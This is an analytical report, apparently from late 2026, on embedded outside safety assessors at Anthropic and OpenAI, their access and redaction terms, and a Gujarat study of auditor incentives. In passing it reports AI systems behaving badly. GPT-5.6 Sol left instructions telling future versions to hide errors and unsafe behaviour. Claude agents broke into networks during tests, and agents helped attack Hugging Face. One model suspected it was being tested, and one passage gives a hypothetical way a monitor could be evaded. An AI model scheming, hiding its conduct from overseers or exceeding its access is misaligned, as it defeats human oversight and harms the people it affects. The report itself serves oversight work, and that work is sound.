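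The exclusion could leave some safety questions without a good answer. Many monitoring systems read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, the monitors would miss more, but an evaluator who did not know about the change might still trust them. She could test for this indirectly by giving the model hard problems and forbidding it to write down any steps. If it solved them, it could evidently do a lot of unseen reasoning. But she would not learn from this test how much further the design could be pushed, or whether the next model would be harder to monitor.

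Evaluators face a similar problem when making forecasts. If a model improves suddenly, they would like to know whether the cause was a new design, which might lead to further jumps, or more computing power. Evaluators who examine a model's internal activity also need to know enough about its structure to look in the right place.

Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This makes the exclusion less severe, but Anthropic judges the stakes, and the team has to know enough about the design to realise it should ask.

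### No veto, but some redactions

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review. It has now agreed to the terms METR asked for after that review. The embedded team can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot block publication.

Anthropic can require the team to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed beforehand. Fixing them early prevents the company from inventing a reason to keep an embarrassing finding secret after reading it. If a training method is on the list, Anthropic could remove the description of the method but not METR's conclusion that it had made a model less safe, unless that conclusion also revealed how the method worked. Anthropic and the team will disagree about borderline passages, and the company has an interest in reading the categories broadly.

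METR is protected by its right to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they contained. If METR calls a redaction unjustified, readers will not be able to check, but Anthropic will have to answer an accusation from an evaluator it chose. METR also told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets a useful precedent by opening with a statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. If the embedded team's reports have no similar statement, readers will have reason to be suspicious.

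METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows why it helps to have someone read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

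Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but most readers would have imagined a number well below 1.97. Only someone with the private report could point this out. Brinsa complains that the public still received "the verdict without the evidence", because so much of the supporting detail was redacted. METR had begun studying Anthropic's research in August, before the company announced the embedded team, so the review may not be a fair test of the October terms.

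### Separating the six from the rest of METR

The six work under enforceable agreements and cannot share what they learn with the rest of METR. Infobae reports that they cannot share it even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Some barrier is clearly needed because METR, which has about 25 technical staff, has detailed knowledge of how two close competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, monitor their AI agents. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, shows that it published its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system on 22 October, a week after Anthropic's announcement. METR also signed an agreement in November to assess OpenAI from the inside.

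This barrier is stricter than it needs to be to keep secrets from OpenAI. If METR uses different people to investigate the break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's tests, those investigators cannot ask the six what they have seen, although both groups are studying the same company. The two groups will duplicate some work and may miss a connection between their findings. But the stricter rule is easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide which colleagues have a good enough reason to know.

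It is also unclear what happens when one of the six leaves the team. Reuters had reported that negotiators were discussing a ban on working inside two laboratories at once, but its story on the final terms mentions neither that ban nor a waiting period between assignments.

### A flaw that a rival probably shares

Suppose the team discovers that Anthropic's monitoring software shortens very long transcripts before checking them, so an agent could misbehave in the middle of a long run without setting off an alarm. The team suspects that OpenAI's software does the same, because checking every word is expensive. This example is invented, but METR employees found new weaknesses when they tested Anthropic's monitoring in March and OpenAI's in October.

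The team can tell Anthropic about the flaw immediately. It can also publish the finding without Anthropic's permission, because the finding concerns the company's risks and practices. If the redaction categories cover security weaknesses, Anthropic could remove the technical details, since they would help people evade the monitor. METR could then report that a serious weakness existed and say whether it agreed with the redaction. OpenAI would find out at the same time as everyone else, and might not learn enough to recognise the same flaw in its own system.

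Warning OpenAI privately before publication would be safer, but the published terms do not mention this. The right to publish a report does not cover disclosing an unpublished finding to a competitor, and the information barrier seems to forbid such a disclosure. If a METR colleague were testing OpenAI's monitor, the six could not even suggest that she look at long transcripts. The hint might help her find the flaw within a day and make OpenAI safer, but it would break METR's promise to Anthropic.

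The terms also leave unclear how much METR could say about other companies in its public report. It could probably recommend that any developer who shortens transcripts check for the same weakness, but it could not responsibly claim that OpenAI had the flaw without evidence from OpenAI, which a separate agreement would cover.

METR could save the finding for an industry-wide report, like the one it published in May, and describe the weakness in general terms without naming anyone. But that report came out about two months after the assessment ended, and a similar delay would leave a monitor broken for a long time.

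Irregular had an easier decision when it learned that its test network was open to the internet. The fault was in its own equipment, so it could warn its clients without revealing anyone else's secrets. Here the flaw is in Anthropic's system, and the simplest solution is for Anthropic to warn OpenAI or let METR do so. Anthropic might agree, since an accident at OpenAI would probably harm the whole industry, but it might also hesitate to tell its closest competitor about a weakness it had not yet fixed.

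The contract could settle this in advance by allowing METR to warn other developers about a type of flaw, without naming Anthropic, after the company has had a fixed time to repair it. Security researchers often give software makers such a period, commonly 90 days. A flaw in the monitoring of live agents would justify a much shorter limit.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei mentioned bank supervision in his pledge, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to catch dangerous risk-taking before it hurts the public. Anthropic acknowledges the parallel is imperfect.

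The comparison with resident examiners is most useful as an argument for having evaluators work on site. An examiner who is there all year can notice a change while there is still time to reverse it, and learns which questions to ask. An evaluator who watches a model during training has the same advantages over one who first sees it a week before release.

The comparison to bank examiners is much weaker as a description of METR's power. The law requires a bank to admit its examiners and show them its records, and the regulator behind them can order changes and impose penalties. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. If the team concluded that a training run was dangerous, Anthropic could continue the run anyway or end the arrangement. METR could tell the public what had happened, which would embarrass a company that has advertised the team's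 presence, but that may not be enough when a delay would cost billions.

METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner. Bank regulators generally keep examination findings confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors, and use their legal powers to get problems fixed. METR has no such powers and has to rely on publication, so the redaction terms matter more than they would for a regulator, because a finding that METR cannot publish may have no effect.

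Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has made a similar criticism, citing Anthropic's links to the AI safety movement from which METR emerged.

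METR's policies address the financial part of this problem. It takes no payment from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading developers or at their direction, and promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. These policies don't prevent an evaluator from going easy on a friend. Banking regulators rotate their examiners partly for this reason, but rotation is awkward for METR because each new team member would be one more person who knew Anthropic's secrets and might later evaluate a competitor.

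### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also gives the team as much to read as an employee, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up while also trying to design its own tests. Based on his experience of security audits, he warns that a small team can find real problems in the areas it reaches but cannot say much about the rest.

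AI tools could help with the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. But if the team used Claude to read Anthropic's records, it too would be relying on a model it was assessing.

The reply to Krell is that the arrangement is a first stage, and he accepts much of this. He prefers having it to not having it, calls it a pilot, and says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Anthropic is building up its other partnerships and has begun talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

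A team of six could answer narrow questions, such as whether a particular training run stayed inside its sandbox or whether staff followed the company's rules before a particular release, but it could not certify that nothing dangerous was happening anywhere in the company. Under the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), the team's access might support AAL-2 conclusions about the areas it examines. AAL-3 requires authority to examine anything, so METR could not reach it by sending more people while architecture is excluded.

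METR may also struggle to send more evaluators. If all six are technical, they already make up about a quarter of METR's technical staff. Until METR can hire many more researchers, enlarging the team at Anthropic will leave fewer people to examine Anthropic's competitors.

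## OpenAI's four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after METR's team started work at Anthropic, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own question and its own terms, which are mostly narrower than METR's at Anthropic but give outsiders more than OpenAI's ordinary testing contracts did a year earlier.

### What OpenAI offered in 2025

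OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company worked with outsiders before anyone proposed embedding them. Some organisations ran their own tests on a model. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods, as with its open-weight model gpt-oss, because few outsiders had the resources to repeat the experiments. OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. It also asked specialists in fields such as biology to try a model and report how much it helped them.

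By default, OpenAI gave testers models that it meant to release. When a test required more access, it could supply early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or the chain of thought. It offered every assessor compensation, either money or free use of its models, and never made this depend on the result. Some assessors declined the money.

The publication terms were much stricter. OpenAI reviewed and approved each publication for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts it released, anything a tester produced with an unreleased model was confidential, and so were the terms of the agreement. A tester under such a contract needed written permission even to explain how the contract had restricted its work. The contract defined whether a model was "non-public" by the date of the proposed publication, so the rule on unreleased models mattered less once a model went on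 sale. The restriction could last much longer for a model that OpenAI never released.

Those terms were tolerable for testing a product shortly before launch, but they would have made little sense for an assessor studying training runs and internal models, because almost everything it learned would have been confidential.

### Apollo Research and the four claims

Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will put in roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. They will study subversion, in which a model tries to weaken the training or controls meant to keep it or its successors within limits. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an example OpenAI had already published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training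 for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

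Apollo can examine the claim about training by reading a model's reasoning alongside the rewards it received, and by querying checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If a model earned higher rewards when it hid its mistakes, and later checkpoints hid mistakes more often, training probably encouraged this behaviour. In related joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what the automatic grader rewards over what the user asked for.

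The claim about tests is harder to confirm, because a clean result could mean that the model is safe, that the tests were weak or that the model recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that a high score could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without that threat. Apollo could find this only because OpenAI let it read the reasoning.

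Apollo's answer about internal use depends on its answer about detection. If Apollo concludes that OpenAI could miss suspicious reasoning, then finding none in OpenAI's records of internal use is much weaker evidence that there was none.

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at the safety group Nightingale think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. They are probably right about reassuring findings, since examining selected models over selected months can't show that subversion never happened, though one well-documented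 attempt would be enough to disprove a claim.

Apollo Research has reason to want more than a test at release. *Scheming research* lists its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026, which found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models Apollo compared it with. That same month, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol helped to attack Hugging Face. The assessment may still have been accurate, because it compared Sol's risk with that of other models, and a different model did most of the damage. But it could not have shown what hundreds of agents would do together on OpenAI's network.

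### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that follow-up questions on confidential matters also go through OpenAI.

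Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI includes employee discussions and attestation in its general protocols for embedded assessments, so the other assessors may face a similar rule.

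Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a safety test because a new model kept failing it. Apollo could look for the old results in the records it is allowed to see. If it found them, it could report the episode, subject to redaction, without OpenAI's confirmation. If the results lay outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. OpenAI could confirm it, correct it or refuse.

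There is a good argument for requiring some confirmation. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and see only part of a project, and a published error could damage both the company and the assessor. A careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. But OpenAI may be the only second source, and it has an interest in the answer. Asking for an attestation also reveals to the company what somebody said, and if the list of authorised employees is short, a manager might easily work out who said it.

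Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to answer honestly, because readers will notice a report full of refused attestations. It gives the engineer less protection. She would be safer if Apollo could combine several interviews into one request or take the matter to someone outside her chain of command.

### METR and a single training run

METR has agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards that shape its later behaviour. METR will sample checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts, and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems to find failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It decides what to investigate within that run and which experiments to try. OpenAI's description, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, doesn't give a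 team size or an end date. WXPR reports that the assessors in general may publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

Choosing the largest run prevents OpenAI from picking an easier one without changing the rule, but METR will learn little about smaller runs or models already in use. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes that proposal, in which METR said independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

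A second METR project would test OpenAI's monitoring systems more broadly than the exercise it published in October. In November, METR and OpenAI had agreed to the project only in principle and were still discussing its scope.

### Transluce and the tests themselves

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. OpenAI runs these tests after training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce does not state the size of its team. OpenAI must approve each member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

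The team will have access to a few models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI. It can read their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many old transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. It can also run some of its own tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

If Transluce wants more access, it must ask OpenAI, which decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This protection takes little effort and is useful because it shows readers what Transluce wanted to examine but could not. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly.

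Transluce controls the text of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. The public may therefore learn that OpenAI's tests work well on released models, but not whether they failed on a more capable one. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the omission could be important. The committee will receive the complete findings.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and examine how test results influence release decisions. This second project may be more valuable than the pilot, because a good test is of little use if the people who decide on a release ignore the result.

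### Goodfire and the prospect of a shared monitor

Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's software to study a model's internal activity during training. They will monitor training runs, help find the causes of unwanted behaviour and try to improve alignment. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mother Jones complains that Goodfire's promise of "deep access" is vague. The published descriptions don't specify the length of the engagement or the size of the team.

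Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might want to sell itself to its client has an incentive to please it. Still, of the four engagements, Goodfire's comes closest to a monitoring service, because its staff will watch models while they change instead of examining them afterwards.

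If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all wanted the same company to monitor their training, they would first have to decide who receives the alarms. Goodfire reports mainly to the people who build the models. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alarm about agents probing its internal network and let the run continue, so better detection alone might have changed nothing. A shared monitor would need a duty to report serious alarms to someone who can stop a run and isn't responsible for finishing it on time.

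Secrecy would hinder Goodfire's kind of monitoring more than it hinders ordinary testing, because the monitoring requires knowledge of a model's design, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. The monitoring software could run on each developer's own machines and send out only short notices of an alarm's time, type and severity. A central team could then compare patterns across clients without seeing anyone's model. But the provider would still need engineers to adapt the software to each design, with separate engineers for each competitor.

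The provider would also have to stop doing two jobs at once. Goodfire both watches for problems and helps correct them, so if it later reported that a correction had worked, it would be judging its own advice. The provider could repair models for some clients and monitor them for others, though a small company may not have enough customers to turn down half the work.

Developers would need common definitions before anyone could compare their results. If one developer counted every attempt to open a forbidden file as an incident and another counted only successful attempts, the first would appear to have worse models because it was more cautious.

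Even a well-designed shared monitor could fail at every client on the same day, for example after a faulty software update. Each developer would need to keep its own, differently built monitor, and the provider could install updates at one client at a time. An outside organisation would have to test the shared monitor at each company, because software that works on one developer's models may not work on another's. METR's proposed second project at OpenAI could be a first version of this testing. Until developers accept conditions like these, it seems safer for them to use separate monitors and share what they learn than to rely on one monitor for everyone.

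### Beside Anthropic's terms

Apollo and Transluce have published the clearest terms at OpenAI. The table compares them with those of METR's embedded team at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices, excluding customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after training |
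| Access to staff | Much like a colleague working on alignment risk | Employees authorised by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
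| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Two reports; information from staff needs attestation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The redaction rules for Transluce at OpenAI and METR at Anthropic differ more than they seem to. Almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, so OpenAI could in principle ask Transluce to remove most of its evidence. Transluce's main protection is its right to say when redactions have meaningfully affected its conclusions. METR's redaction categories at Anthropic should leave less room for dispute.

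The timing of publication may also differ. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which was that developers should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's November protocols also include disclosure periods. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because publishing that doesn't help attackers.

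The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because its other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also lets Transluce go directly to a board committee when OpenAI's executives are the problem, an arrangement Anthropic has not announced for METR.

### Altman's promise

OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, ITPro reports, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The company's announcement did not mention Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's "employee-like access".

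In its defence, OpenAI says it has started with the access that matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors will get access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important for testing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

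Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Colleagues often argue about a decision in messages and record only the outcome in a document, so an assessor trying to understand why staff let the June test run continue would probably want to start with the messages.

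OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep outsiders out of its Slack, which presumably contains product plans, legal questions and personal matters such as salaries. As a compromise, it could give assessors access only to the channels where staff discuss safety incidents and training runs.

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which largely settles the factual dispute about its own work. Apollo describes its pilot as a first step towards broader rights. Two of the assessors OpenAI chose have therefore made clear that they do not yet have what Altman described, and it is hard to read the published terms any other way. Whether he has broken the promise or only postponed it depends on what follows the pilots.

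Mowshowitz points out that none of the four engagements includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Longer pilots alone would not fill this gap. Apollo could find that a model behaved well during a period when staff were skipping required reviews. An assessor would need permission to ask about the reviews to discover they were being skipped.

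### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC the three had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

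Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, WXPR reports. According to Mowshowitz, all three employees were closely involved with that investigation. After OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Balesni recalled that during his last week he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise.

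The two accounts could both be true. For example, an employee who gave an evaluator a document without permission would have both communicated with an evaluator and broken a rule on sensitive information. Neither CNBC nor WXPR reports what information was involved in these cases, who received it, whether the recipients were already bound to secrecy or how OpenAI has treated similar breaches. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the company enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for being too helpful to investigators. All three were involved in the same investigation, which is a reason to ask about the company's motive but does not prove one.

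Whoever is right, employees who suspect that speaking frankly to evaluators could get them fired will probably keep their answers short. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. His account needs confirmation, because he is in dispute with OpenAI and was describing other people's fears.

An auditor can read every document a company provides and still not notice that nobody ran a particular test. Employees know which results surprised them, which warnings a manager dismissed and where forgotten data is stored. Von Arx told NPR that interviews help outsiders to "find your blind spots". A well-informed employee could have told the Hugging Face investigators on their first day which data was missing.

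Fear can also distort comparisons between companies. If Anthropic's staff talk freely to METR and OpenAI's staff do not, METR will hear about more problems at Anthropic, even if OpenAI has as many. A shared assessor that ignored this difference would in effect reward the company whose staff are more afraid to talk. The assessor could reduce the error by reporting how many employees it interviewed, who chose them and whether anyone else was in the room.

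OpenAI could make the rules clearer without giving up control of its secrets. The assessors have already agreed to confidentiality, so the company could state in writing that an employee who honestly answers an assessor's questions on an agreed subject does not breach company policy. It could also tell employees which categories of information remain off limits. Employees would then know before a conversation what they could safely say, which seems fairer than finding out afterwards.

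### Four assessors and nobody in charge

OpenAI says it will keep working with several outside organisations to build a healthy field with varied skills and approaches. Dividing the work is also practical, because METR is already stretched between competing developers and could hardly do it all alone. If one assessor withdraws or makes a serious mistake, the others can continue, and OpenAI cannot silence every outside critic by ending one contract.

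Some of the work overlaps usefully. Apollo will examine whether strong tests bring out subversion, while Transluce will assess the strength of OpenAI's tests for related behaviour. Apollo's question about detection is close to METR's proposed study of the monitoring systems. If two teams reach different conclusions about the same system, readers will know that at least one method has a weakness.

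All four assessors depend on OpenAI for access, and much of their evidence will come from its records. Having four therefore protects against one assessor's errors much better than against missing data.

The Hugging Face attack also shows that assessors with separate scopes can miss how a serious failure developed. Agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, staff misread an alarm in June, and the attack took place during a test in July. Under an arrangement like the present one, Apollo might have studied the training, METR a different run, and Transluce a different set of tests. Each could have written an accurate report, but nobody would have had the job of connecting the training, the alarm and the staff's decision.

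OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in the best position to combine what the four assessors find. Transluce's agreement guarantees the committee an unredacted report, and similar guarantees from the other assessors would let it compare their findings. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so the public would still depend on an internal body for the overall judgement.

OpenAI could instead appoint one of the four, or a fifth organisation, as lead assessor. The lead would read every full report, ask the teams about contradictions and publish a list of the models, periods and practices that none of them had examined. It would need OpenAI's permission to see everything, and would learn so much about the company that an information barrier would be especially important if it also worked for a rival. Two of the obvious candidates have already worked with rivals. Apollo assessed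 Meta's Muse Spark model in May 2026, and METR has a team inside Anthropic.

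## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the choices in AI

OpenAI chose its four assessors, and Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture. If a developer also pays the auditor it chose, this is a developer-pays model. Most industries use some version of this model, and some of the best evidence of how it affects audits comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that randomly assigned factories to keep the old audit system or switch to a new one.

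### Auditors whom the factories hired

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have yearly environmental audits because government inspections were failing to enforce the standards. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

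The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. A plant that filed no report risked closure. But the plants hired and paid their own auditors, and they paid very little. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly looked at them.

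The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
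- They sent technical staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

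The colleges held a different class of certificate and never audited plants of this kind, so they did not compete with the auditors whose work they checked.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a range in which a plant looks legal without standing out. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

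Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent of readings. It did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more honestly at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. This largely rules out the explanation that the new system had attracted more honest firms.

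About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

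The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants probably responded most because an honest report exposed them to a greater risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit.

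In AI, METR and Apollo can publish findings but cannot fine anyone. Better incentives might make their reports more accurate without changing developers' behavior much, unless someone with power over the developers acts on the reports.

### Which change made the difference

The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pay from a central pool, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses, because every plant in the new system got all four and there were too few plants to test each change alone. The timing gives some evidence about the bonus. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, as one would expect if auditors became more candid. But something else may have changed that year, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

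Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. If auditors had received higher pay without repeat checks, they could have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings. Repeat checks would have achieved less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have kept attracting customers. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors with too little money to do the sampling. If a group of AI developers set up a central pool but kept the right to choose their own auditors, they could not cite Gujarat as evidence that the arrangement would work.

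### When hiding a bad finding pays

A simple formula shows why these changes might work together. Suppose an auditor has found something bad and cares only about money. Let q be the added chance of losing the client if the auditor reports the finding, and V the value of that client. Let p be the chance that someone exposes the auditor for hiding it, and L the loss if that happens. Hiding pays when

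q × V > p × L

The table uses invented values of 0.5 for q, 0.2 for p and $10 million for L. The auditor's total income is $10 million in every case.

| Auditor's clients | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, worth $10m | 0.5 × $10m = $5m | 0.2 × $10m = $2m | Hide |
| Four, worth $2.5m each; only the one concerned might leave | 0.5 × $2.5m = $1.25m | $2m | Report |
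| The same four, but each of the others has a 10% chance of leaving too | $1.25m + 3 × 0.1 × $2.5m = $2m | $2m | No difference |
| The same four, who would all leave together | 0.5 × $10m = $5m | $2m | Hide |

This is an advantage of a shared provider. With these figures, reporting is cheaper for the auditor whenever the client is worth less than $4 million, or 40 per cent of the auditor's income. But the advantage depends on each client deciding separately whether to keep the auditor. Developers might all drop an auditor with a reputation for harshness, or one that had exposed a practice they all followed. If reporting on one client created a 10 per cent chance of losing each of the other three, that would be enough to cancel the benefit of having four.

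The result also depends on how much exposure would cost the auditor. By its own account, Irregular kept all its clients after the break-ins, so L may be lower than an outsider would expect. If exposure cost only half the auditor's income, the expected loss from hiding would fall to $1 million, and even the auditor with four independent clients would do better to hide. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors with few competitors have more reputation to protect, but add that, judging by recent American history, this isn't enough to keep reports reliable without a regulator.

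In Gujarat, random assignment brought q close to zero because a plant could not dismiss its auditor. The repeat checks raised p. Each plant had a one-in-five chance of a repeat check, so an auditor who invented readings at five plants would face a 67 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.8^5, if the checks are independent). Better pay and the bonus raised L because they gave an auditor more to lose by being caught.

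The formula leaves out honesty and professional pride, which can make people report problems even when it costs them money. It also leaves out an easier form of dishonesty, avoiding finding anything in the first place. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped the sampling. An AI evaluator could choose an easy test or stop a week early, leaving no hidden finding for anyone to expose.

### Why pollution is easier to recheck

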